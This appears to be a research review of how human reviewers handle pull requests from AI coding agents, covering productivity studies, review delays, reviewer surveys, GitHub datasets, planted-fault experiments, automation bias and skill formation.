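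The estimate for releases is also the least secure. Releases rose by 29% among adopters of Claude Code but hardly at all among those who adopted GitHub's or OpenAI's interactive agents. Developers may also adopt tools when they are about to be busy, which would inflate the estimates. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software, and found that its adopters made 23% more commits in the long run. Some of that increase may be Docker's own effect. The 23% is small compared with the 109% for interactive agents, but a similar bias could account for much of the 20% rise in releases. Quartz (2026) pointed out that code written today may ship months later, and that the research leaves out companies' internal software.

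### Slower reviews at hundreds of firms

Chen and Stratton (2026) measured review itself in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using data from Jellyfish, a company whose software shows managers what their engineers are doing. The software combines code activity with calendars and records from Jira, a task-tracking program. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI agents early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. They measured finished work by the number of Jira tasks resolved; a task is resolved once its code is in use.

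The paper's results have changed over several revisions. Woodruff (2026) summarised the 14 November version in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Engineers | about 700,000 | 720,542 |
| Data run until | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
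| Tasks resolved | no significant change | +13.7%, of borderline significance |

In August, Chen and Stratton could rule out a rise of more than 12% in resolved tasks, but their November estimate is above that. The difference could be explained by the change in the set of firms or by the five extra months of data, by which time firms had used agents for longer and the models had improved. The claim that agents add code but no finished work fitted the August version but is now too strong. In the November estimates, finished work grew a little over a third as much as pull requests did.

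According to Woodruff, the November version gives a 56.1% increase in the time from submission to approval. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, active review took 58.5% longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6%.

Delay alone doesn't show whether reviewers had too many changes or worse ones. In the textbook model, a team working at half its capacity would take about 55% longer per change if it received 35.7% more changes, even if they were no harder to review. The comments suggest that quality mattered too, and in the August version Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of changes needed revision. An AI-generated article, Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), uses this finding to argue that the problem isn't only a shortage of reviewers. Requests for revisions per pull request nearly doubled while the size of pull requests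 stayed flat. If poor drafts are the cause, better drafts would help more than extra reviewers. However, He et al. found that AI-labelled changes went through no more rounds of revision than others, though they took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge.

Approval rules can also create a queue. One engineer told Chen and Stratton that after AI-written commits caused outages, the company required a senior engineer to approve any AI-written code. Pipeline Mag cites another interview, with a junior engineer whose project had only one authorised approver, a senior colleague who could look at the work about once a week. Faster reading would not remove delays like these, because they depend on who has permission to approve code and when.

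The firms in this research seem to have responded differently from He and colleagues' company. Woodruff reports that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. The number of pull requests rose by 35.7%, so review labour per pull request rose by about 6%. Bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff had written two days earlier that most teams end up approving changes without proper checks, but withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

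The two results are compatible. An average firm with 36% more pull requests could move people from writing code to reviewing it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests had tripled, and the company had told its engineers that merged pull requests were the measure of success, which rewards quick approval. Woodruff also suspects that firms that pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most, and notes that the paper has no data on outages.

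Chen and Stratton used their model to project output over the next five years. If reviewing continues at its present speed, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. It rises by 341.4% if reviewing speeds up as much as coding. Projections this far ahead depend heavily on the model, but the size of the difference explains why firms will want faster reviews. Woodruff worries that firms will speed up reviews by approving more changes automatically, which looks the same on a manager's screen as people reviewing faster.

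### Figures from companies that sell tools

Jellyfish supplied Chen and Stratton's data but checked their manuscript only for confidential information. Vendors' own reports deserve more caution. When Jellyfish presented an early version of the research, covering 500 companies, it said code quality didn't seem to be suffering. Faros, another analytics company, reached the opposite conclusion in its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), under the heading "More code. Declining quality. Accelerating incidents." The two companies had data on different organisations and chose their own measures, and both sell software to managers worried about these problems.

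CircleCI, which sells a service that builds and tests code automatically, has more direct data on unmerged work. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), published in its newsletter, draws on more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026. On a typical day, the number of active runs on feature branches, where developers prepare changes before merging them, was 40% higher than in the first quarter, but most teams were not delivering any faster. The article concludes that work is piling up before the merge. That may well be true, but the number of runs also rises when an agent tests the same unfinished change repeatedly.

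### When agents open the pull requests

An agent team can widen the gap between code output and review faster than any of the companies in these studies did. In *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory* (Cate, 2026), an engineer describes a system in which one agent assigns work to others. The system produces about two pull requests an hour, including on weekends, which leads to around 50 releases a day. The average developer at He and colleagues' company took more than a month to open that many pull requests. Cate expected November's output to be roughly double that of September or October.

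Cate doesn't give the size of these changes. If they matched the median of 61 lines at He and colleagues' company, one person reading 400 lines an hour would need nearly eight hours to review each day's release. At that company's average of about 290 lines, which a few very large changes raise, it would take 36 hours. Cate has people review a written specification for each large feature before the agents divide it up, so people do some of the checking before any code is written.

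Hiring more reviewers would help less than these hours suggest. In Chen and Stratton's November data, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews. Developers usually get to know code by writing it or by reviewing earlier changes to it. When agents write the code, only reviewing is left, so each change that nobody reads makes it harder to find someone qualified to review the next one.

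## How do people review changes written by agents?

Reviewers who don't have time to read every change closely have to decide which ones to read and how carefully. Newman and colleagues give the most detailed account of how people decide, based on a study of a large multinational software company where developers have wide access to AI tools. They first interviewed 24 developers, choosing most of them because they commented on more pull requests than nearly anyone else in two large repositories. In July and August 2026 they surveyed a random sample of the company's reviewers and analysed answers from 2,590 people.

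Each respondent saw only some of the questions comparing reviewing now with reviewing before AI, so most of these questions had between 242 and 322 respondents, far fewer than the survey as a whole. About 9% of the people invited took part, and they described their own experience from memory. They were reviewing work that colleagues had produced with AI, so applying the results to teams of agents goes beyond what the survey covered.

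### A shift toward design and intent

Of the respondents asked, 71% agreed that their reviewing had moved toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees said they had made this shift because AI tools caught small errors first, which left them time for larger questions. Others said they had too many changes to read every line anymore, so they had to pick what mattered most. The survey question doesn't show how many respondents shifted for each reason.

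Reviewers also spend more effort checking that a change solves the right problem (56% agreed, 15% disagreed). One reason may be that they hear about the design later. Of the respondents, 44% agreed that authors discuss the design with reviewers in advance less than they used to, and 20% disagreed. An agent can build a working version quickly, so some teams now review the design and the code in the same pull request. At the online shop, a reviewer might not learn about the choice between retrying and queueing until the retry code is finished.

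### What has become more common, and what hasn't

Newman and colleagues asked how often reviewers encountered particular problems compared with before authors used AI. The remaining respondents in each row saw no change.

| Problem | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large or touched too many files | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain or justify a change when asked | 49% | 26% |
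| I reviewed less thoroughly than I wanted to | 47% | 19% |
| I felt pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| The code looked correct but was wrong in a way that was hard to notice | 40% | 26% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| I lacked information about the author's intent or reasoning | 31% | 33% |
| The same kinds of mistakes appeared across many changes | 24% | 32% |
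| The description or title lacked context I needed | 20% | 47% |

The differences are statistically significant in every row except those on testing and on the author's reasoning.

The answers about explanation seem to conflict. Authors are worse at explaining their changes, yet descriptions have improved and reviewers don't report missing the author's reasoning more often. A likely explanation is that AI tools write fuller descriptions than busy developers did, and authors' weaker explanations show only when a reviewer asks about something the description doesn't cover. One interviewee asked an author why he hadn't done something another way, and learned that the AI had chosen the approach and the author had left it alone. Another ended up coaching an agent indirectly, because the change's author just passed the review comments along to it.

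An agent team could make this worse, as the unexplained 50-second limit at the online shop suggests, but Newman and colleagues didn't study agent teams.

The problems are also less frequent than the comparisons may suggest. Only 24% of respondents said that, at least half the time, authors failed to explain their changes, while 47% said that changes were too large that often. Interviewees complained that authors ignored their comments, but survey respondents reported this less often than before. Newman and colleagues point out that the interviewees were senior people with heavy review loads, some of them working on old code that AI tools handle badly. The interviews therefore describe the reviewers under the most pressure better than typical reviewers.

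Reviewers used to read a careful colleague's work less closely than a beginner's. One interviewee now reviews every change as closely as an intern's, because a colleague's name on a change no longer shows how much of it that colleague wrote or checked.

### Fatigue and the limits of AI help

Among respondents, 56% said code review left them more mentally drained than before, while 24% disagreed. 53% said they had less patience and focus for it. Reviewing also became less rewarding, with 62% saying that exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring, and one interviewee described passing feedback straight through to language models. Some authors pressed for speed, and another interviewee said "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

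Of the respondents, 43% agreed that review had become less valuable for keeping up their understanding of the codebase, and 38% disagreed. Keeping up that understanding through review matters more as agents write more of the code.

Of the respondents, 62% agreed that keeping up with the volume of reviews had been difficult in the previous six weeks, and 18% disagreed. Of the full sample, 82% had used AI for reviewing, most often to understand a change. Among respondents, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% thought it had made them faster.

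Neither using AI to review nor seeing its comments was linked to less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. People who had used AI to review still had trouble keeping up, and they reported slightly more difficulty than people who hadn't (a correlation of 0.16). Overloaded reviewers are probably more likely to try AI, which could hide a real benefit, so the result doesn't rule out that AI review saves time.

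### What reviewers say helps

Respondents also chose the two most helpful strategies that didn't depend on AI reviewers. These are some of the 14 on the list:

| Strategy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own changes before submitting them | 41% | 27% |
| Give reviewers more context on the author's intent and decisions | 36% | 26% |
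| Document unwritten knowledge about the codebase | 40% | 19% |
| Have management encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Require a change to be ready before asking for review | 41% | 15% |
| Block changes over a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Tell reviewers how the change was made and how well its author understands it | 18% | 10% |
| Hold training or knowledge-sharing sessions | 12% | 10% |

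In a separate question about AI tools, respondents' favourite option was for authors to run an AI review on their own changes before asking a person to review them. The top choices in both questions move work from the reviewer back to the author.

These are opinions about what helped, and Newman and colleagues didn't measure whether reviews improved. The ranking also favours common strategies. Only 12% of respondents had come across training sessions, but 10% put them in their top two. Size limits were also rare, although oversized changes were the problem people most often said had grown.

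### How often nobody comments

Researchers can check people's memories of reviewing against records on GitHub. Most of this research uses AIDev, a dataset compiled by Li, Zhang and Hassan. The full dataset has 930,292 pull requests from five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Researchers usually use a smaller part that includes reviews and comments. It covers 33,596 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025, in 2,807 public repositories with at least 100 stars.

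AIDev has several biases. It leaves out companies' private code, and its agents are much weaker than those of late 2026. It recognises agents by visible marks such as account names, so it can count agent-written code as human if a developer submits it without such a mark. It doesn't distinguish agents that worked alone from those that a developer supervised closely. Finally, a few repositories dominate the totals. The 404 with at least ten agent pull requests are 14% of the repositories in the smaller set but supply 83% of its pull requests.

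*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of the agent pull requests. Only AI systems reviewed another 23%, and a person took part in reviewing the remaining 16%. These figures understate human attention because Duma and colleagues had to count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had read and approved it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, about half of all pull requests were approved without comment.

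The 16% figure is also weak evidence of how people treat agents in particular. When Duma and colleagues looked only at repositories with both agent and human pull requests in their data, people had visibly taken part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. In the remaining repositories, the figure for agents works out to about 10%. In many of those, developers may seldom review anyone's changes in writing.

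*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) compared settled agent and human pull requests from the same repositories and did find a difference in the fastest merges. Within two minutes of opening, 9.6% of the agents' pull requests had merged with no recorded review or comment, against 2.9% of the humans'. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer could read about 13 lines in that time. But the developer who launched the agent may have read the code before the pull request was opened. Project owners or members launched 44% of the agent pull requests but wrote only 28% of the human ones, so they were probably often merging work they had requested themselves.

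These habits may have changed since mid-2025. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) mainly covers what practitioners write about review, but it also includes histories from a different set of GitHub repositories. In those repositories, the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human pull requests, about 14%, in early 2026. But at He and colleagues' company, the share of all pull requests without human review rose over a similar period.

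Agarwal and colleagues warn that their result depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who had started the agent. Agent pull requests get more independent review than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

### What reviewers write

In repositories with both agent and human pull requests, Duma and colleagues sorted human comments by their wording. About 26% of the comments on agent pull requests told an AI tool to do something, such as fix a formatting error or run a test, compared with under 2% on human pull requests. A team that counts every human comment as scrutiny will therefore overestimate how much people evaluate agents' work. Even the remaining comments include brief ones such as "lgtm" (looks good to me), because Duma and colleagues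 could not reliably separate those from criticism of the code.

Haider and Zimmermann used a language model to sort 19,450 comments on particular lines of agents' changes by theme. According to Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, the most frequent theme was whether the code worked correctly, followed by restructuring, documentation and style. At Microsoft in 2013, comments were most often about code improvements, and defects ranked fourth. But the two studies used different categories, and Haider and Zimmermann had no human pull requests for comparison, so the difference may not be due to agents.

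Farrag looked for review comments that bring in knowledge from elsewhere in the codebase. In one case, an agent had changed a file in a note-taking program, and the reviewer's whole comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function." That function already existed in a file the agent hadn't touched. Farrag wrote a program that checks whether the names in each comment belong to existing code outside the change. He ran it on 92,042 comments on agent pull requests opened up to September 2026 in repositories from a list based on AIDev.

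The program found such a reference in 6.5% of the comments. In a check of 600 comments from agent and human pull requests, about 80% of the references it reported were real, but it found only 44% of the references that existed. It found 59% of those in agent pull requests, so the true share is probably nearer 9%.

Reviewers pointed to outside code more often in larger repositories, with the odds rising by 35% for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. Farrag set out to test whether agents need more of these pointers in a large codebase because they see only part of it. But comments on human pull requests showed a similar rise, and the small extra rise for agents disappeared under some reasonable analyses. A simpler explanation is that a larger codebase has more existing code to point to. Agents on a team like Cursor's, where each worker sees one task, might still need more pointers,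 but Farrag's data can't show whether they do.

### Does a review make merging more likely?

Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, found that 71.5% of the agent pull requests in AIDev's smaller set had merged, 21.6% had closed without merging, and the rest were still open. In their model of the merged and closed requests, having at least one review correlated most strongly with merging. Larger changes were less likely to merge. So were changes whose commit history someone had overwritten during review, which makes it hard for a reviewer to see what is new. Adding tests or making more commits made no clear difference once the model included the other factors.

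Nachuma and Zibran also read 60 of the pull requests, half of them merged. In all 30 that merged, a reviewer had made specific requests and the agent had met them closely enough to be accepted. The most common reason for failure was disagreement about the design, in ten cases. The uniform result among merged pull requests may partly reflect the labels used. Each pull request got a single label for what drove its outcome, and most of the available labels, such as "incomplete solution", already describe a failure.

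None of this shows that asking someone to review an agent's change will help it merge. Reviewers may choose to spend time on changes that already look promising, and some repositories may both review more and merge more. The model also doesn't appear to separate human reviews from automated ones, although AI systems were the only reviewers in 59% of the reviewed cases that Duma and colleagues counted.

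### Why results vary by repository

Russo measured how much depends on the repository, using the time from opening a pull request to merging or closing it. Suppose repository A settles three pull requests after 1, 2 and 4 hours, and repository B settles three after 20, 40 and 80 hours. The waits within each repository differ by a factor of four, but B's typical wait is twenty times A's. Most of the variation is therefore between the repositories. Russo expressed this as a share:

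between-repository variance ÷ (between-repository variance + within-repository variance)

For agent pull requests, 39% of the variation came from differences between repositories that remained after accounting for the size and type of the change, the agent, and the repository's popularity, language, age and size.

Russo then compared 10,623 agent pull requests with 36,102 human ones from the same 280 repositories. The variance between repositories in how long pull requests took was 1.76 times as large for agents. In a repository one standard deviation slower than average, a typical agent pull request takes about 2.8 times as long as in an average repository, and a typical human one about 2.2 times. Rejections also varied more between repositories for agents, but there was no clear difference for the number of comments or rounds of review.

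It is unclear why the repositories differed. Written rules are unlikely to explain much, because only 7 of 316 repositories had a stated policy on agent contributions while agents were submitting them. The role of the person who launched the agent also explained little. Unwritten rules, or automatic merging that public records don't show, may explain some of the difference. Some of it may also arise before review, since the size of agents' changes varied between repositories in a similar way.

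Comparing agents by their merge rates is risky. Nachuma and Zibran found that 82.6% of Codex's pull requests were merged, but only 43.0% of Copilot's. In Russo's data, 285 of 392 repositories had received work from only one of the five agents. A high merge rate could mean that an agent writes better code, or that the people who use it work in repositories that merge quickly. Russo recommends that a project compare its agents' pull requests with those written by its own developers.

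Repositories with several kinds of agent did not show larger differences than the others. But we can't tell from this whether agent teams' changes are harder to review, because a team can also be many copies of one kind of agent running under a single account.

### Who bears the cost of review

AI makes it less work to write a change, but someone still has to establish that it is acceptable. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries. Most had reviewed more than 20 AI-authored pull requests, and 78% said the number of pull requests needing review had gone up. One respondent said it feels unfair "if it saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour".

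Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work passed on to reviewers when a pull request looks complete but doesn't make clear what it is for, how it was tested, or who will maintain it. The reviewer then has to find out while other work waits.

To see how much reviewers trust AI-written changes, the researchers described eight kinds of change that had passed all automated tests. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept each one without further explanation, first if a human had written it and then if an AI had.

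| Kind of change | Likely to accept from a human | Likely to accept from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Restructuring that should not change behaviour | 52% | 20% |
| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The largest drop was for restructuring, where passing the tests is weak evidence because the tests may not cover the behaviour that changed. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps, because the AI question always came second and only that question mentioned additional explanation from a human, which may have prompted people to want one.

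Many respondents screen AI-authored changes before reading them. Two-thirds want the automated tests to pass first, and 42% want evidence that a known person will maintain the code. The most common reason for putting off a review was a vague or generic AI-written description, which 65% selected. Only 13% said they now review AI-authored changes last, and 19% use the same criteria for starting a review no matter who wrote the change.

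This screening could shut out newcomers, who have no record on a project, but respondents mostly wanted to keep contribution open to them. When they suspected that a newcomer had submitted AI output with little thought, 56% would ask the person to show that they understood the change, while 13% would close a submission that looked like unedited AI output. A good response to the first feedback was highly influential for 82%, compared with 23% for an active GitHub profile. Newcomers now have to show effort by answering questions, because a polished description is no longer a sign of it.

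Several respondents now put less effort into reviewing what looks like unedited AI output, sending a short checklist instead of long, educational comments. When asked for one rule their team should change, some suggested limiting how many AI-authored pull requests a contributor can have open at once. Others wanted evidence suited to the risk, such as a plan for undoing a database change.

Rahman and colleagues recruited some of their participants from projects known to receive changes written by agents, and people annoyed by those changes may have been more willing to answer. The results are also self-reported, and many reviewers may be less strict in practice when a colleague is waiting.

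Practitioners who write publicly about code review disagree on what should happen next. Agarwal and colleagues used a language model to help sort 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. Some writers worry that developers will burn out as their work shifts from coding, which many enjoy, to reviewing, which many don't. Open-source maintainers complain of poor contributions that take more work to check than to make. Others argue that people can leave reviewing entirely to AI. The collection is good evidence that people hold these views, but not of how common they are, because it over-represents enthusiasts and companies with something to sell, and AI may have written some of the posts.

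## Do reviewers catch the faults in agent-written changes?

No experiment seems to have measured yet the share of faults that reviewers catch in changes made by agent teams. Nobody can calculate this detection rate on a real project, because the faults reviewers miss stay unknown until they cause trouble. Revert rates also leave out these unknown faults. To measure detection, researchers have to give reviewers code with known faults, usually ones the researchers planted. The closest experiments use small programs or short pieces of code, so they can show how human reviewers go wrong but can't supply a detection rate for a team's work.

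### Why agent code may be harder to judge

A programmer who changes unfamiliar code by hand usually has to understand it first, or the change won't work. Spinellis (2026), in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, argues that AI removes this check, so a reviewer can accept a change that passes the tests while wrongly believing they understand it. Spinellis cites psychological research in which people overestimated how well they could explain devices such as a sewing machine or a photocopier. He thinks the same could apply to algorithms and software design, though the research was not about code.

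He also says that faulty code from language models tends to look correct, because the models produce likely continuations of a text. Careless names and a muddled layout used to warn reviewers that an author lacked the skill for the task, but agents' code seldom has these signs.

An agent usually runs the tests and revises its code until they pass, so the faults that reach a reviewer are mostly ones that the tests don't cover. Reviewers notice some of these. The trade publication LeadDev reported in *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that project maintainers often reject AI-written code that has passed the tests in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. Their objections concerned coding style, the project's standards and the project's more complex logic.

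An example shows what can still get through. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes faults planted to test AI reviewers, including an insurance calculation that always divides by 365 days. Suppose an insurer asks an agent for a function that works out what a customer owes for part of a year:

```python
def premium_due(annual_premium, start, end):
    days = (end - start).days
    return round(annual_premium * days / 365, 2)
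```

The agent adds a test to check that 181 days of cover in 2027 costs £362 when the annual premium is £730, and the test passes. But 2028 is a leap year, so 183 days is exactly half the year, and the function charges a customer covered for that long £366 instead of £365.

The names are clear and the arithmetic does what it appears to do. The function is wrong only because this insurer divides by the actual number of days in the year, a rule that appears in neither the code nor the test. Another insurer might use 365 days every year, so even a reviewer who thinks of leap years can't tell from the diff whether this is a fault. In an agent team, the rule could get lost when the planner hands the task to a worker, like the reason for the online shop's 50-second limit.

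### How many planted faults people find

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 issues in 12 small programs and had 29 experienced developers carry out 72 reviews. Developers started a third of the reviews from scratch, a third from a review written by GPT-4, a leading model at the time, and the rest from a review that listed every planted issue, which the researchers had written but presented as automatically generated.

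| Starting point | Planted issues found (median) | Average time | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 42 minutes | 3.5 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% | 56 minutes | 3.7 |
| A complete review | 100% | 57 minutes | 3.8 |

The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

Developers who started from scratch missed half of the issues under good conditions. The programs averaged about 250 lines and needed no specialist knowledge, and the developers worked at roughly 360 lines an hour, within the usual recommended pace. Only about 14 of the 48 issues affected what a program did, and the others included duplicated code and misleading comments, so the 50% figure is not a detection rate for bugs. The code was also not written by AI.

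GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted issues on average, and the developers who received them found few others. They mostly looked at the lines that GPT-4 had commented on. GPT-4 missed, for example, a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16. Tufano and colleagues recommend that people see an automatic review only after finishing their own. A current model would list more of the issues, but a reviewer who looks only at the lines the model comments on would still miss the issues it left out.

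The 100% result for the complete reviews doesn't show whether developers would have noticed a mistake in them. Those reviews contained no false comments, so accepting everything was the right response.

People do worse when they have to recognise that something plausible is false. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines stating something that must be true when the program reaches them, such as that a price is never negative. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what guessing would achieve on a yes-or-no question. They were about equally confident in both cases.

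Some of the programmers also saw explanations in ordinary language. Poor explanations reduced the odds of a right answer by 42% and made people more confident. Someone who would otherwise have been right 60% of the time would be right about 47% of the time. An assertion is much smaller than a code change, but a team that relies on agents to explain their own work could be misled in the same way.

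### Whether size, complexity or an AI label matters

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes that included a proposed revision they could accept or reject. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the revision was correct, and whether it was labeled as written by a human or an AI. People accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, and it didn't clearly alter the effect of complexity.

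This experiment is the most relevant to large agent-written changes because it tests whether people accept something wrong, and a team's work is likely to be very complex. But each participant judged one short revision. A million-line change is so much larger that the experiment supports only the direction of the effect.

Other experiments with labels give mixed results. Vanderbilt University's *Developer Behaviors in Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024) summarises a study in which 28 participants checked and repaired code written by GitHub's Copilot. The half who were told where the code came from performed better but had a higher workload, while the others often didn't realise that an AI had written it. In an older experiment by Huang, Leach and colleagues, 37 students were slightly less likely to accept changes labelled as written by a machine.

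A label may therefore help someone repair code, but there is little evidence that it helps someone decide whether to accept the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that people may stop noticing a label that appears on nearly every change, as happens in a codebase built by agents.

### What reviewers say they rely on

In a survey reported in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, October 2026), reviewers said they were more suspicious of AI-written code than of human-written code. The survey appears to be the same one used in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, which had 239 respondents. About half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests. Respondents answered matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests.

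| Answer | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| My initial trust is high or very high | 53% | 16% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour usually settle my decision to approve | 41% | 24% |
| Reasoning through the critical cases myself usually settles it | 29% | 55% |
| I block approval if I can't verify one part in time | 19% | 44% |
| Unclear ownership would make me pause the review | 15% | 29% |

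For human-written changes, 78% of respondents said the author's track record influenced their initial trust. AI-written changes have no close equivalent, as the expertise of the person who prompted the AI mattered to 58% and the reputation of the AI tool to 32%. More respondents considered the size of the change when it was AI-written (58%) than when it was human-written (45%). With an agent team, the prompter's expertise may be a poor guide, because that person may have written only the opening instructions and never seen the task that produced a particular change.

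More respondents said they run or inspect tests when checking difficult logic in AI-written changes (65%, against 52%), yet fewer accept tests as sufficient grounds for approval. The insurance example shows why both can be sensible. A reviewer can run the agent's test to confirm that the function matches the agent's understanding, but the test can't expose the mistake about leap years because it contains the same mistake.

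Respondents also said they would spend relatively more of their review time running the code and checking its surroundings, and less reading the description. Nearly twice as many would rewrite part of the logic themselves to verify it (21%, against 11%). Of the 158 who explained why AI-written changes were harder to approve, 41% mentioned missing knowledge of the project and 29% mentioned code that looks right but isn't.

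The survey can't show that this suspicion helps reviewers find more faults, because respondents weren't asked to review faulty changes. The fixed order of the questions may also have exaggerated the contrast, as in the researchers' other results. Even with that possible exaggeration, 35% reported the same or higher initial trust in AI-written changes, and technical reasons for pausing a review, such as weak tests, were about equally common for AI-written and human-written changes. Rahman and colleagues call for experiments that measure defect detection directly.

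### What comments and approvals on GitHub show

Duplicated code is a good test of reviewers because a diff often doesn't show the existing code that the new code repeats. An agent might write a function for formatting prices when the codebase already has one. Both work, but a developer who later fixes a bug in one may not know about the other.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured this in 617 pull requests to crewAI, a toolkit for building agents. They used a model that turns each function into a vector, a list of numbers, so that functions doing similar things have vectors pointing in similar directions. They measured the similarity of two functions by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A pull request's score is its closest match:

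score = max over new functions f, max over existing functions g, of cos(v(f), v(g))

If a pull request adds two functions, and their nearest existing matches score 0.2 and 0.7, the pull request scores 0.7. The average score was 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's. The researchers used a tool to exclude functions that had only been moved or renamed, and checked ten cases by hand.

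The difference suggests that agents repeat existing logic more often, but a high score doesn't prove duplication. Pull requests that add more functions have more chances to score highly. Huang and colleagues don't explain how they scored pull requests that add no functions. If those counted as zero, part of the difference could come from agents adding functions more often.

They then used a program that sorts text by emotion to classify reviewers' comments on a wider set of 3,858 pull requests to Python projects. Most comments were neutral. Comments on agents' pull requests were more often neutral, joyful or sad than comments on people's, and less often angry, disgusted, fearful or surprised. The researchers concluded that plausible code makes reviewers less wary and hides the duplication.

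That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. Duma and colleagues didn't check whether the people who wrote the friendlier comments had missed duplicated code, and a reviewer who notices it can still ask politely for its removal. They also counted instructions to AI tools as human comments, and these would usually sound neutral. Reviewers have little reason to be angry with a program anyway. The emotion classifier was trained on general English, so it may misread technical discussion.

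LeadDev reported on a year-long study of 3.52 million changes at one large technology company. AI-generated changes drew 1.92 times as many discussions that blocked approval and 1.39 times as many comments. The AI-generated code may have had more problems, so these figures don't show what share of faults reviewers caught. They are still some evidence against the idea that reviewers generally approve AI-written code with little scrutiny.

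Reviewers may approve agent-written changes more readily as they gain experience with agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 GitHub reviewers who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the share that were approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June.

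Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, meaning that people check less after many uneventful reviews. But the agents received updates during 2025, and better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against better code as the explanation, though experience and date rise together and are hard to separate. The researchers didn't measure code quality, so they can't say whether the additional approvals let more faults through.

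### Automation bias and accountability

Habituation is similar to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it needs. Psychologists studied automation bias in aviation long before AI wrote code. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a highly reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Participants without the computer did better on the monitoring task.

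People with the computer made two kinds of mistake. In errors of omission, they missed a problem because the computer hadn't flagged it. In errors of commission, they followed a wrong recommendation even though other instruments contradicted it. Spinellis applies the same distinction to code review, where accepting a duplicated routine is an error of commission and failing to notice a missing test is an error of omission.

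The developers in Tufano's experiment added little to GPT-4's list, so they seem to have been at risk of omission errors. But they found as many planted issues as the developers without the list, whereas people in the flight task did worse with the aid. The tasks also differ because checking a pull request can take an hour, much longer than glancing at an instrument.

Making someone answerable for the result may help, but the evidence is uneven. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in a flight simulator. The researchers made some of the pilots accountable, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful to begin with. In a later experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000),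 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced errors by making participants accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

This suggests that putting a reviewer's name on an approval won't necessarily make that person check the code. What the reviewer feels responsible for may matter more, and someone who has to approve fifty changes a day may feel responsible mainly for clearing the queue.

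### Whether developers keep the skills to find faults

To catch a fault, even a careful reviewer must be able to recognise it, and people learn to do that partly by making and fixing mistakes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether AI assistance interferes with this learning. They randomly divided 52 programmers into two equal groups and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. One group had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

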